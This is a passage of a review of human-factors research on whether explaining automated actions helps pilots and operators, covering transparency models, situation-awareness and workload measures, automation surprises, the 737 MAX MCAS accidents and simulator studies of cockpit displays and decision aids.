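# Explaining automated actions to human operators: effects on understanding, workload and oversight in aviation and process control

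## What does it mean to explain an automated action to an operator?

Pilots, air traffic controllers and control room operators spend much of their time monitoring automation that acts on its own or gives them advice. When it does something unexpected, they must work out why before they can judge whether to step in. A display or voice message can explain the action. Since at least the 1990s, researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with technical systems, have tested whether such explanations improve operators' understanding and ability to intervene, or mainly give them more to read when they have little time.

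An airliner descending under automatic control may level off at 10,000 feet even though the crew have set a lower altitude and nothing has failed. Aircraft below 10,000 feet are commonly limited to 250 knots, so the flight management system, the computer that guides the aircraft along its planned route, interrupts the descent to let the aircraft slow down first. *A Cognitive Engineering Analysis of the Vertical Navigation (VNAV) Function* (Sherry, Feary and colleagues, 2001) lists this among the level-offs that crews rarely see in airline service. The same software also levels the aircraft off to meet the radio beam that leads down to the runway, or when the altitude the pilots have dialled in conflicts with the current phase of the flight plan. A typical version picks its altitude target from sixteen possibilities, and no cockpit display shows the reason for the choice. Pilots infer it from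 altitude, speed, pitch and thrust, using rules they have memorised. This is easy in everyday situations but takes a deep understanding of the software in rare ones.

Pilots startled by the automation tend to ask what it is doing now, why it is doing that and what it is going to do next, according to *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding* (Feary, McCrobie and colleagues, 1998). In the early level-off, the aircraft is holding 10,000 feet because it has to slow to 250 knots, and it will resume the descent once it has slowed. Only the need to slow down is an explanation in the strict sense, meaning the reason for an action or a piece of advice. The instruments do not fully show even what the automation is doing now. An altimeter shows level flight but not the mode, the setting that determines how the automation responds to a given input. Feary and colleagues describe incidents in which crews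 knew what the aircraft was doing but not what state the automation was in.

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated system, monitors it and intervenes when needed. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) gives modern aircraft and power plants as examples. In its stricter definition, the computer closes the control loop itself, measuring the process through its own sensors and correcting it through its own controls, while the person adjusts the settings only from time to time. This arrangement creates the need for explanations, because a pilot who did not make the decision to level off has to get the reason from somewhere else. The difficulty remains with better automation and may get worse. The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022)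 describes an "automation conundrum": the more reliable the automation, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and intervene effectively.

### Seeing into automation and seeing through it

Engineers use the word "transparency" in two nearly opposite senses. In human factors, it usually means that the operator can see into the automation, because the display shows what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. In fields such as remote control of robots, it means that the operator sees through the automation as if it were not there, because the connection is so fast and the picture so good that the person seems to handle the distant object directly. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) found the double meaning troublesome and proposed the older word "apparency" for the first sense. Most of the literature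 still uses "transparency" for that sense, and the opposite approach, in which automation works unnoticed in the background, is called seeing-through design.

Seeing-through design can work very well. Electronic stability control in cars compensates for a loss of grip during braking and steering without involving the driver, and Skraaning and colleagues see little technical reason to show drivers its inner workings. They cite MCAS as a failure of this approach. This software on the Boeing 737 MAX pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep an angle. Boeing assumed MCAS was fail-safe and left it out of the flight crew manual. In two fatal accidents, a faulty sensor triggered it, and the pilots fought the system with no means of seeing what it was doing or why.

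Skraaning and colleagues treat this as a warning about seeing-through design, not a refutation of it. They think input from several sensors, better maintenance and a clearer cockpit might have made the hidden function safe. Their argument suggests that hiding the automation makes sense only where the operator will never have to correct it or take over from it. Supervisory control exists because designers usually cannot guarantee this.

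### Three layers of information

The best-known scheme for deciding what to show is the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen, Procci and colleagues developed at the US Army Research Laboratory (*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, 2014). An agent is software or a robot that makes and carries out plans with some independence. The model sorts information about an agent into three levels, which correspond closely to the pilots' questions. In the table, the display examples for levels 1 and 2 come from Chen and colleagues, and the level 3 example comes from a simulator experiment that van de Merwe and colleagues describe.

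| SAT level | What the operator can see | Example of a display | The early level-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals and actions | The agent's current state, goals and proposed actions | A dashed line on a map for a proposed route, which turns solid once the operator confirms it | Holding 10,000 feet |
| 2. Reasoning | The reasons for those actions and the constraints on them | Vehicle icons whose size shows how soon each can arrive and whose opacity shows how well it suits the task | Must slow to 250 knots before going lower |
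| 3. Projected outcomes | Predicted results, chances of success and uncertainty | A red box beside a clock icon for an expected loss of time | Descent resumes at 250 knots |

The vehicle icons can show the reason for a choice that would otherwise look like a mistake. Suppose the agent proposes to send a vehicle that is not the closest to the target. If the closest vehicle appears as a faint icon, the operator can see at a glance that it lacks the right equipment.

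A display can include some of the levels without the others. Chen and colleagues point out that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome to decide well enough, so they foresee cases in which a display could leave out the reasoning. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a later restatement of the model, calls the three levels independent.

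Most experiments have nevertheless added these levels cumulatively. In all 17 studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, the more transparent displays kept what the less transparent ones showed and added to it. In a typical experiment from the 2018 article, participants watched a simulated environment for threats while monitoring a robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. They used four displays in turn: actions alone, actions with reasons, actions with reasons and projections, and all of these with the robot's uncertainty. Adding projections to actions and reasons improved participants' understanding of the robot's reasoning. They also predicted its future state better with all three levels than with actions alone or actions and reasons. Adding uncertainty brought no further improvement, and reported workload did not differ between the displays.

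This result supports showing more information, at least for that task. It cannot isolate the value of the reasons, because no participant saw actions and projections without them. Skraaning and colleagues also judge the evidence for the SAT model too inconsistent to validate it. The three levels are still useful for describing what a display contains.

### What the operator knows

The structure of the SAT model comes from human factors researcher Mica Endsley's work on situation awareness. The SAT levels classify information on a display, while Endsley's describe what the operator has taken in, so a displayed reason does not change awareness if the operator doesn't read it. Her short definition of situation awareness, which *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Situation Awareness* quotes, is "knowing what is going on". Her longer definition has three parts, each of which depends on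 the one before: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen to them in the near future. In the early level-off, a pilot perceives that the altitude has stopped falling and the speed is dropping, comprehends that the aircraft is slowing to meet the limit, and projects that the descent will resume and perhaps that the aircraft will now be late in reaching its next assigned altitude.

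Researchers measure situation awareness mainly in two ways. One is to test it with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes the simulation at moments participants should not be able to predict, hides the displays, and asks what was happening, what it meant and what would come next. The score is the share of answers that match the true state of the simulation. In *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, for instance, participants in a flight simulator answered 38 written questions over six freezes of up to five minutes each. They turned to their right to write so that they could not see the instruments.

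SAGAT usually detects differences that researchers had reason to expect. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of earlier reviews, reports that it did so in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that had used it as intended. Its practical drawbacks are that it requires freezing the task, which is impossible in a real flight, and that writing good questions takes a detailed analysis of the task. The reviews also disagree on whether the interruptions disturb performance.

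The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is much simpler. After the task, participants rate the demand on their attention, their supply of attention, and their understanding of the situation. The overall score is understanding minus the difference between demand and supply, so workload is part of the measure of awareness. In *The effects of a dual task on gaze behavior* (2024), pilots with few flying hours flew a simulator with and without a second task. Their average SART score fell from 21.5 to 18.0 with the second task, but their ratings of understanding did not change significantly. Based on the average ratings, changes in demand and supply accounted for about four fifths of the fall.

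Most of the studies that *Measuring Situation Awareness* covers found no significant correlation between SART and measures that question participants directly. The review gives several reasons. Self-ratings seem to reflect confidence and workload as much as awareness, and people who have done well tend to rate their awareness highly regardless of what they knew. A more basic problem is that pilots cannot lower their ratings to account for something they don't know they missed.

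SAGAT and SART have already given conflicting results in research on explanations. Van de Merwe and colleagues cite a simulated mission with a helicopter and uncrewed aircraft in which transparency improved SAGAT scores but not SART scores. When the two conflict, SAGAT deserves more weight as a measure of understanding, because an explanation could plausibly raise an operator's SART score by making her more confident, or lower it by giving her more to attend to, without changing what she knows.

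### What the task takes out of the operator

Mental workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. The usual measure is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that participants fill in after the task, rating mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. It is inexpensive, but *Multimodal EEG and Eye-Tracking Assessment of Perceived Mental Workload and Situation Awareness* (2026) points out that a rating given afterwards misses moment-to-moment changes. For example, an explanation that takes ten seconds to read in the middle of an emergency may barely affect a rating that covers half an hour.

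The total NASA-TLX score can also be hard to interpret. Van de Merwe and colleagues report a study in which more transparency raised the score mainly because participants rated physical demand higher, although they had only received more text. The experimenters suspected that participants had counted the extra reading as physical work.

Secondary tasks give a less subjective measure. The experimenter adds a second task, such as responding to occasional signals, and asks participants to do it as well as they can while putting the main task first. If the main task takes up more capacity, performance on the second task drops. The drawback is that the second task adds workload that operators do not have in real service.

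Eye tracking requires neither a questionnaire nor an extra task. Cameras record where people look, for how long, and how wide their pupils are, but a longer look is hard to interpret. In one experiment in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues, people looked at the displays for longer as transparency increased, which was interpreted as a sign of more information processing. Other researchers use looking time as an indicator of awareness. *Measuring Situation Awareness* warns that eye movements also respond to workload and emotion, and that they capture perception but not comprehension or projection. A pilot who looks at an explanation for a long time may be absorbing it or struggling with it. Eye tracking is therefore most informative when the experimenter also tests what the person understood.

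### Help or one more thing to read

Two predictions about explanations compete, and each has a sensible mechanism behind it.

The hopeful prediction is that explanations reduce workload, because operators who get none have to work out the reason for an action themselves. The pilot in the early level-off has to collect the altitude, speed, mode and flight plan, hold them in mind, and apply a rule she may not have used for months. A few words about the speed limit would replace most of this work. Van de Merwe and colleagues argue that operators use less working memory when they can see information directly on a display. They discuss the possibility of a "free lunch", in which transparency offsets some of the harm that automation does to awareness without giving up its benefits. Chen and colleagues add that the system can take over calculations the operator would otherwise have to make, such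 as the chance that a plan will succeed.

The opposite prediction is that explanations add to workload, because the operator has to find, read and check them. Chen and colleagues themselves expected workload to rise with the amount of information, and thought that handing calculations to the system would only partly offset this. Skraaning and colleagues went further, writing that a radical version of the seeing-into approach, applied to advanced automation, "will almost certainly result in information overload". Checking is the step designers can most easily overlook. A message that the aircraft is slowing to 250 knots protects against an automation error only if the pilot reads it and compares it with the airspeed.

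Extra workload could undo the gain in awareness. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) found in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* that awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose in an inspection task using uncrewed vehicles. The workload in that study did not come from explanations, so the finding shows only that the risk is real.

The predictions are compatible. Much probably depends on how much inference an explanation replaces, how long it takes to read, and what else the operator is doing. Reading "Slowing to 250 knots" beside the altitude would take perhaps a second. If the pilot had to call up a page on a screen below her line of sight to read the same reason during a busy approach, the explanation could add more work than it saves. The measures described above can distinguish these outcomes. If the saved inference outweighs the reading, SAGAT answers about meaning and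 the near future should improve while workload stays level or falls. If the reading outweighs the saved inference, workload ratings should rise and responses should slow down. An experiment can also find both effects, with operators understanding more but acting later.

The value of better situation awareness depends on how strongly awareness is related to performance. Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness*, pooled 87 studies from 2000 to 2024 and found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2021) were more sceptical after an earlier analysis of 678 effects from 77 papers. The average correlation was 0.26, so awareness accounted for about 7% of the variation in performance. Individual effects plausibly ranged from slightly negative (−0.15) to strong (0.60), and Bakdash and colleagues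 concluded that interventions that improve awareness may not meaningfully improve performance.

Neither analysis shows that raising awareness causes better performance, since skilled operators may both be more aware and perform better. If an explanation improves SAGAT scores in an experiment, that is good evidence that operators understood more. To learn whether they also step in sooner or reject wrong advice, the experimenter has to present them with a failure and record what they do.

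## What happens when pilots do not know what the automation is doing or why?

*Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports a three-year study for NASA of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. The 757 was an early airliner with a "glass cockpit", in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The pilots liked the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload, their errors and their ability to manage the flight. Wiener summed up their puzzlement in three questions, now well known, about what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. About 55% of pilots with more than a year on the 757 agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them. About 20% agreed that the flight management system still had modes and features they did not understand.

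About a decade later, Hutchins, Holder and Hayward surveyed 757 and 767 pilots at another airline for *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation* and found "remarkable stability" in these answers, although pilots felt more comfortable with the automation as they gained experience.

### What surprised the pilots

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, asked Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline to describe in detail times when the automation had surprised them, because ratings do not show what happened in the cockpit. Of 887 pilots, 135 replied. Pilots who had a surprise to report were probably more likely to reply, so the survey is better evidence of the kinds of surprise that occur than of how often they occur.

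In one incident, air traffic control told the crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, but the crew did not change the cruise altitude stored in the computer. When the aircraft reached the point where the computer should have started the descent, it flew on. By the time the crew worked out why, their speed had dropped from 280 to 190 knots. They started the descent themselves, and the computer then took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its planned path, which set off an air traffic control alert. No equipment had failed, and the computer was still using the old cruise altitude, which the crew had forgotten about.

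Sarter and Woods call such events "automation surprises". In 25 of the reports, pilots could not picture the descent path the computer had calculated, so they sometimes could not anticipate or understand what the computer did to stay on it. Another 28 reports concerned mode changes the pilots had not commanded. The researchers also watched ten crews train for the 737-300. The crews quickly learned "recipes" for standard tasks, but at the end of the course many still did not fully understand how the functions fitted together.

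To find out how much these gaps mattered, Sarter and Woods put 20 airline pilots in a training simulator for an hour-long flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had an average of about 1,000 hours of experience with glass cockpits, and six were finishing their training. An instructor played the other pilot and air traffic control. The experimenters built in events that would expose misunderstandings and asked the pilots questions during quiet periods without stopping the flight.

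Fewer than six pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route, but they did much worse in unusual situations. On this aircraft, the autothrottle, which sets engine power, drives the levers towards take-off power until the speed reaches 64 knots. A pilot who abandons the take-off at 40 knots has to disconnect it, or the levers will move forward again after she pulls them back. When the instructor asked for their procedure, 16 of the 20 pilots left out this step, and one of the four who included it did not know what it was for. Only five pilots could name both of the main mode indications they should see during the take-off run. Seven did not know any way to leave the automatic approach mode once the aircraft had locked on to the runway's radio beams, which they might need to do at short notice to avoid another aircraft.

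Some pilots could recite how the autothrottle works but had not used that knowledge when they needed it. Others were unaware of gaps in their knowledge. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said afterwards. This suggests that attitude surveys understate the problem, since pilots can only report gaps they have noticed.

The experiment was limited to 20 volunteers and one aircraft type, and many of its results come from answers to hypothetical questions. Some pilots argued that they would have held the throttles back by hand. Sarter and Woods doubted this, because a pilot who does not expect the throttles to move has no reason to hold them. The results establish that experienced pilots had serious gaps in their knowledge, but they are weaker evidence of what those pilots would have done in a real emergency.

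### How a mode changes without a command

Sarter and Woods use "mode awareness" to mean the ability to track and anticipate what an automated system does. This awareness was easier to maintain with older systems, which changed mode only when the operator told them to. A modern flight management system also changes mode when the aircraft reaches a target, such as a selected altitude, or approaches a safety limit.

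The automatic mode change that pilots reported most often begins when a pilot selects Vertical Speed mode and sets a steep climb. The autopilot keeps the nose up to hold the requested rate, but the engines cannot sustain it and the aircraft slows down. When the speed leaves the permitted range, the system switches to Level Change mode, which uses pitch to keep the speed in range rather than to hold the climb rate. The nose comes down and the climb rate falls sharply, although nobody has touched the controls. A short label on the attitude display shows the new mode. When Sarter and Woods asked what happens if the climb rate is too high, none of the six trainees and only nine of the 14 experienced pilots could say.

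A pilot can also change the mode without meaning to, because the same input has different effects at different times. According to Sarter and Woods's reconstruction, this contributed to the crash of an Indian Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990. The pilot selected a lower altitude during the approach. He was apparently unaware that the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previously selected altitude and had therefore entered a phase called altitude acquisition. In that phase, selecting a lower altitude activates Open Descent mode. The engines went to idle, and the aircraft held its speed by pitching down and descending fast, regardless of the altitude limits programmed for the approach. The crew discovered the problem about ten seconds before the aircraft hit the ground short of the runway, too late to get power back from the idling engines.

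The cockpit displayed the active mode throughout. Sarter and Woods suggest that the pilot did not expect the mode to change and so may not have been watching the label. If they are right, the accident counts against the idea that pilots only need more information. Text beside the label explaining the mode change would probably have gone unread too. A sound or other signal that drew his attention might have helped more.

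### Poor feedback or an impossible job

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989; published in a Royal Society journal in 1990) argues that the problem is poor feedback, not automation itself. In one of his cases, a China Airlines Boeing 747 slowly lost power in an outer engine in 1985. The autopilot corrected the resulting pull to the right until it could correct no further. The crew then had too little time to find the cause, and the aircraft fell 31,500 feet before they regained control.

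Norman's second case involved no automation. In 1979, the captain of a commuter aircraft became incapacitated, and may have died, while landing on Cape Cod. The first officer said that they were too low and got no reply, but he thought nothing of it because the captain, who was also president of the airline, hardly ever replied. The aircraft crashed. Norman takes this as evidence that silence is the problem whether a person or a machine is flying. He asks the reader to imagine a first officer in place of the 747's autopilot. The first officer would probably have mentioned that he was having to correct more and more, and wondered aloud why.

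Something similar did happen on a flight whose crew reported a fuel leak in 1987. The second officer noticed that the level in one tank was dropping although the engines were drawing fuel from another. He could not explain this but told the captain, who then saw that the control wheel had turned to the right. The autopilot had been quietly compensating for a growing imbalance. The second officer's remark about *what* was happening was enough to start the crew looking for the reason. This supports Norman's call for feedback, but it does not show that automation needs to give reasons.

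Norman argued that designers leave out feedback partly because the automation works without it, so the design looks finished. He acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to build automation that kept a crew informed the way colleagues do. Existing attempts tended to provide too little information or to annoy the crew with repeated comments, like a "back-seat driver".

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, doubted that people could monitor automation. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a source of information for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Designers install a computer because it makes decisions better or faster than a person, and then ask a person to check those decisions. The person cannot verify in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can judge only whether the results look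 acceptable.

Operators also find it hard to take over from automation. Their manual skills fade without practice, yet they need those skills most when something unusual has gone wrong. They also need an up-to-date understanding of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An explanation could supply some of that understanding, but it could not restore lost skills.

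Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for it until it is beyond control, and she wanted systems to monitor themselves for unusual corrections. But she was more doubtful about how much information can achieve. She thought operators would not watch a screen of correct values if the computer almost never failed. She also cited an experiment by Ephrath in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. Her argument therefore favours signals that interrupt operators over explanations they must choose to look at.

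### The Boeing 737 MAX

Pilots of the aircraft in the Bangalore crash could have read which mode the automation was in, but Boeing 737 MAX pilots had no such indication for the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

According to Skraaning and colleagues, MCAS originated in Boeing's effort to compete with the Airbus A320neo without the expense of a new airframe. The larger, more efficient engines did not fit under the wings of the old 737, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up. This changed how the aircraft handled and made it easier for pilots to raise the nose too far and risk a stall, in which the wing loses lift. Boeing wanted the MAX to feel like earlier 737s, partly because training pilots on a new type is expensive, so it added MCAS, software that moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS worked only while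 the pilots were flying by hand, and it used readings from a sensor that measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air.

Boeing had considered a light to warn of an MCAS failure but later merged it with the failure light for a related system. The company also asked to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual and training material, and the regulator approved. According to minutes from a Boeing meeting, presenting MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact".

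On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that a replacement sensor on the aircraft was miscalibrated. That sensor was the only source of data for MCAS. A summary of *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by the Indonesian accident investigators KNKT, adds that the aircraft had had similar problems on its previous flight. That flight's crew filed an incomplete defect report, and nobody fixed the fault. Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) reports that the investigators listed nine contributing factors.

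Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa. All 157 people on board died, Key.Aero reports, bringing the total for the two accidents to 346. (Skraaning and colleagues print 364, evidently by swapping two digits.) According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, the stick shaker, which warns of a stall by vibrating the control column, started immediately after take-off and did not stop. The nose then went down four times without a command from the crew, and they did not recover from the fourth. The false reading again came from a single sensor. The US accident investigators, the NTSB, concluded that the sensor had lost its vane, most likely in a bird strike.

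Investigators disagreed about how much to blame the design. The Ethiopian report named MCAS and its false sensor input as the probable cause. The NTSB agreed that MCAS belonged in the probable cause but objected to the wording, according to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*. The French investigation agency, BEA, lists inappropriate crew actions alongside the damaged sensor and MCAS in *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*.

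Skraaning and colleagues blame Boeing's deliberate choice to make MCAS invisible to pilots, after first planning for some visibility. This explains the pilots' predicament well, but a simpler engineering explanation also fits. The FAA's *737 RTS Summary* (2022), the US regulator's review of the aircraft's return to service, lists reliance on a single sensor first among the safety issues, followed by the way MCAS reset itself and activated again. The redesigned MCAS compares both of the aircraft's sensors, according to a Boeing statement printed by World of Aviation (2019). That change makes a false activation less likely whether or not the pilots understand the system. Secrecy left the crew unable to understand an engineering fault that already existed.

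### Would the pilots have read an explanation?

The 737 MAX flights offer a rough test of whether an explanation would have prevented these accidents, and they suggest that general knowledge of the system did not decide the outcome. Lion Air's pilots had no account of MCAS in their manual when they crashed. Boeing then gave all 737 MAX operators information about it, four months before the Ethiopian crash according to the NTSB, but the Ethiopian aircraft still crashed. The crew on Lion Air's previous flight had similar trouble with the same aircraft and landed it, although Boeing had not told them about MCAS either.

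This comparison is only suggestive, since the flights differed in many ways and information in a bulletin is no substitute for a message at the moment the nose goes down. But such a message would have had to compete for the pilots' attention with a vibrating control column in the few minutes after take-off. It might also have misled them, because MCAS lowered the nose in response to data indicating that the angle of attack was too high, and a display using the same data would have given that as the reason. The pilots would have benefited only if they had checked that reason against their other instruments and recognised it as false. A warning that the two sensors disagreed would have been more useful than an accurate explanation of why MCAS was acting.

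Other evidence suggests that pilots often miss information in front of them. During the simulated approach in Sarter and Woods's experiment, the radio beam guiding the aircraft down failed and its indicator vanished from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at that display. Norman took part in an informal re-enactment of the 1987 fuel leak in a NASA simulator, where the second officer failed to notice the turned control wheel despite having read the report of the original incident. However, a missing symbol and a slow movement are both poor cues, and pilots might be more likely to notice a well-designed message.

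Accidents are also a biased sample. Investigators study the flights on which hidden automation did harm, not the far larger number on which it worked and the crew never needed to know what it was doing. Norman noted that accident rates had fallen as automation spread. The accidents are good evidence that opacity can do serious harm when automation goes wrong, but finding out whether explanations would reduce that harm requires experiments with displays that show the reasons for automated actions.

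### When automation can stay silent

If operators overlook much of what they see, every extra message needs a justification. The best argument for leaving messages out is electronic stability control in cars, which Skraaning and colleagues credit with saving thousands of lives a year. An explanation during a skid would arrive while the driver was busy steering, and would give the driver nothing to decide. Bainbridge similarly wrote that large numbers of flashing red lights in control rooms confuse operators more than they help.

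Even Norman's argument allows for automation that gives no feedback. If equipment never failed and could handle every situation, he wrote, it would need no operator and so no feedback. Stability control is not perfect, but it comes close enough because its corrections are brief and leave little for the driver to take over. If it stops working, the driver still has an ordinary car. The 747's autopilot instead built up a correction over time and then left the crew with the whole problem at once. MCAS was worse because it failed by repeatedly taking wrong actions that only the pilots could counter.

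Automation that works without informing the operator is thus easiest to justify where its failure would only remove some help. Designers can also make a function work unnoticed in normal use and alert the operator only when its corrections grow unusually large or its sensors disagree. An autopilot designed this way could have warned the 747's crew while they still had time to look for the failing engine.

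## Do displays that give the automation's reasons help pilots?

Researchers have tested professional pilots in simulators with displays that show more about the automation than an ordinary cockpit does. Most of these displays made the automation's current state clearer or indicated how much to rely on its advice. Few gave the automation's reasons, so the kind of information each experiment tested matters.

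### Labels that name the manoeuvre

The software that guides the MD-11 airliner's climbs and descents uses 289 rules to choose its targets and control modes. Pilots see the result on the flight mode annunciator, a strip of short labels on the main flight display. During a descent it may show PITCH and IDLE, which means the engines are idling and the aircraft holds its target speed by raising or lowering its nose. Feary and colleagues point out that these same two labels appear during more than three different manoeuvres.

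One is the "late descent", which begins when the aircraft has had to fly past the point where it should have started down. The software then targets a speed about 10 knots below the maximum, to get back to the most efficient path as quickly as possible. Another is the "descent overspeed", which occurs when the calculated path turns out to be too steep. Here the software holds a slower speed until the path flattens out. The standard labels for the two are identical, and only the target speed differs (355 against 340 knots in one example). A pilot who confuses them may be surprised by the higher speed, and may not realise that in a late descent the aircraft is more likely to miss an altitude restriction further on.

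Feary and colleagues replaced the standard labels for the two control modes with a single phrase, such as LATE DESCENT or DESCENT OVERSPEED. They tested the new labels with 27 MD-11 pilots in a simulator without motion or an outside view. One group flew with the standard labels. A second group also flew with the standard labels, but had spent up to two hours the night before on a laptop course, the Vertical Navigation Tutor, which taught them to work out the manoeuvre from those labels. A third group took a version of the course illustrated with the new labels and then flew with them.

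All three groups flew from Portland to Seattle. The experimenters stopped the simulator at eight points and asked what the aircraft was doing, what it would do next and what the labels would then show. This was a variant of SAGAT in which the instruments stayed visible. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Question | Standard labels | Tutor, standard labels | Tutor, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
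| Current manoeuvre and targets | 65% | 70% | 80% |
| Current manoeuvre alone | 60% | 70% | 83% |
| Next manoeuvre and targets | 79% | 77% | 83% |
| Next labels | 79% | 86% | 91% |

The pilots with the new labels did significantly better than the standard group on the current situation, and significantly better than both other groups at predicting the next labels. The tutor alone did not significantly improve performance on any measure.

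Part of the advantage probably came from the test itself. The questionnaire used the same phrases as the new labels, so the other pilots had to translate from the standard labels. The pilots with the new display also had fewer items to choose when predicting the next labels. The best evidence of real understanding is therefore the question about where the next altitude target would come from, which did not depend on the new phrases. The new-label group scored 96% on it and the standard group 64%, again a significant difference. The new-label group did better despite having much less experience of the aircraft, an average of 604 hours against 1,672.

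No group used the new labels without the tutor, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. It also measured only understanding. The pilots were told to leave the automation engaged for as long as possible and did not have to take over from it.

A phrase such as LATE DESCENT mainly describes the automation's current action and goal, which is level 1 in the SAT model. The word "late" hints at a reason, but pilots had to learn from the tutor why the target speed is so high. The result therefore supports clearer status labels, backed by training, more than it supports explanations. One drawback of the new labels was that several pilots missed the information about how the aircraft was controlling its speed.

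### Showing how confident an aid is

Pilots who know only that an aid is right 80% of the time cannot tell which of its answers are wrong. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) suggest that this partly explains automation bias, the tendency to rely on the automation's output instead of checking the information oneself. They studied a neural-network aid that helps pilots detect and handle in-flight icing. Some pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while others saw a display of its current confidence and how that confidence had changed over time.

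The pilots who saw the aid's confidence changing matched their trust more closely to its performance and showed less automation bias. But they also tended to reject low-confidence advice even when it was right.

Such rejections are sometimes reasonable. If an aid's stated confidence of 40% is accurate, its advice will be wrong more often than right. But that advice may still be the best available, if every alternative is less likely to be correct. A confidence level helps the pilot decide how far to rely on the advice, but it does not show what the advice is based on, so it does not help her judge whether there is a better alternative.

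### Reasons for choosing an airport

When an aircraft cannot land at its destination, someone has to choose another airport, often quickly. NASA developed the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner for a future in which fewer pilots fly each airliner and an operator on the ground helps them in emergencies. The planner estimates the risk of landing on each runway within 200 nautical miles, using factors such as weather, terrain, runway length and the state of the aircraft. It recommends the runway with the lowest risk.

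Sadler, Battiste and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, tested such displays with 12 airline pilots at a simulated ground station. All but one had more than 10,000 hours of flight experience. Each pilot used an automated planner in six scenarios, finding airports for six aircraft in each under time pressure. In two scenarios, the planner showed only its recommendation and basic facts such as runway length and distance. In two others, it added the chance of landing successfully at the first attempt (for example, 55%). In the remaining two, it also showed the reasons for that figure, such as conditions on the way to the airport or during the approach. The pilots could look up the underlying information in every scenario.

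Pilots checked considerably less when the display included the percentage. With the recommendation alone, they looked at the airport's weather broadcast or landing charts 61–65% of the time. With the percentage, whether or not the reasons were also shown, they did so for 28–34% of low-risk recommendations and 41–44% of high-risk ones. When the risk was low, they asked about other airports 74% of the time with the recommendation alone, 38% with the percentage, and 37% with both the percentage and the reasons. When the risk was high, they asked about three quarters of the time in all three versions.

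Adding the reasons therefore made almost no difference to how much pilots checked. Twelve pilots are too few to rule out a small effect, but there is no sign of a large one, since the figures were 38% and 37%. Pilots did report the most trust when they had the reasons. According to the paper's abstract, they also agreed with the planner more often as transparency increased, but this effect was not significant in the analysis. Pilots accepted most recommendations in every version.

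One pilot's comment casts doubt on how much pilots learned from the reasons. In an interview afterwards, he suggested a decision method for the planner that was effectively the one it already used.

It is also unclear whether less checking was a good thing. In the simulation, the planner always recommended the option it calculated to be best, so pilots lost nothing by accepting its recommendation unchecked. If the calculations were wrong on a real flight, doing the same could send an aircraft to the wrong airport. The experiment shows that a single reassuring number can save work, but it does not show that pilots can tell when to trust that number.

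*Human Automation Teaming* reports more favourable results for an aid that runs on an electronic flight bag, the portable computer on which pilots keep charts and documents. The aid gave insight into the reasoning behind its recommendations. Twelve airline pilots used it in a simulator and reported that it made diversion decisions easier and reduced their workload. However, the aid also let pilots communicate with the automation and left them to carry out the decisions. Any of these features could explain the pilots' favourable reports, and their opinions are weaker evidence than their decisions would be.

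### How a suggested route changes the search

Advice can influence pilots even when it comes without reasons. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to plan routes around bad weather on a computer. Ten pilots sketched their own routes on a map, and the computer calculated the time and fuel. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask the computer for a route that met them. The last ten had the same tools as the second group, but the computer suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem.

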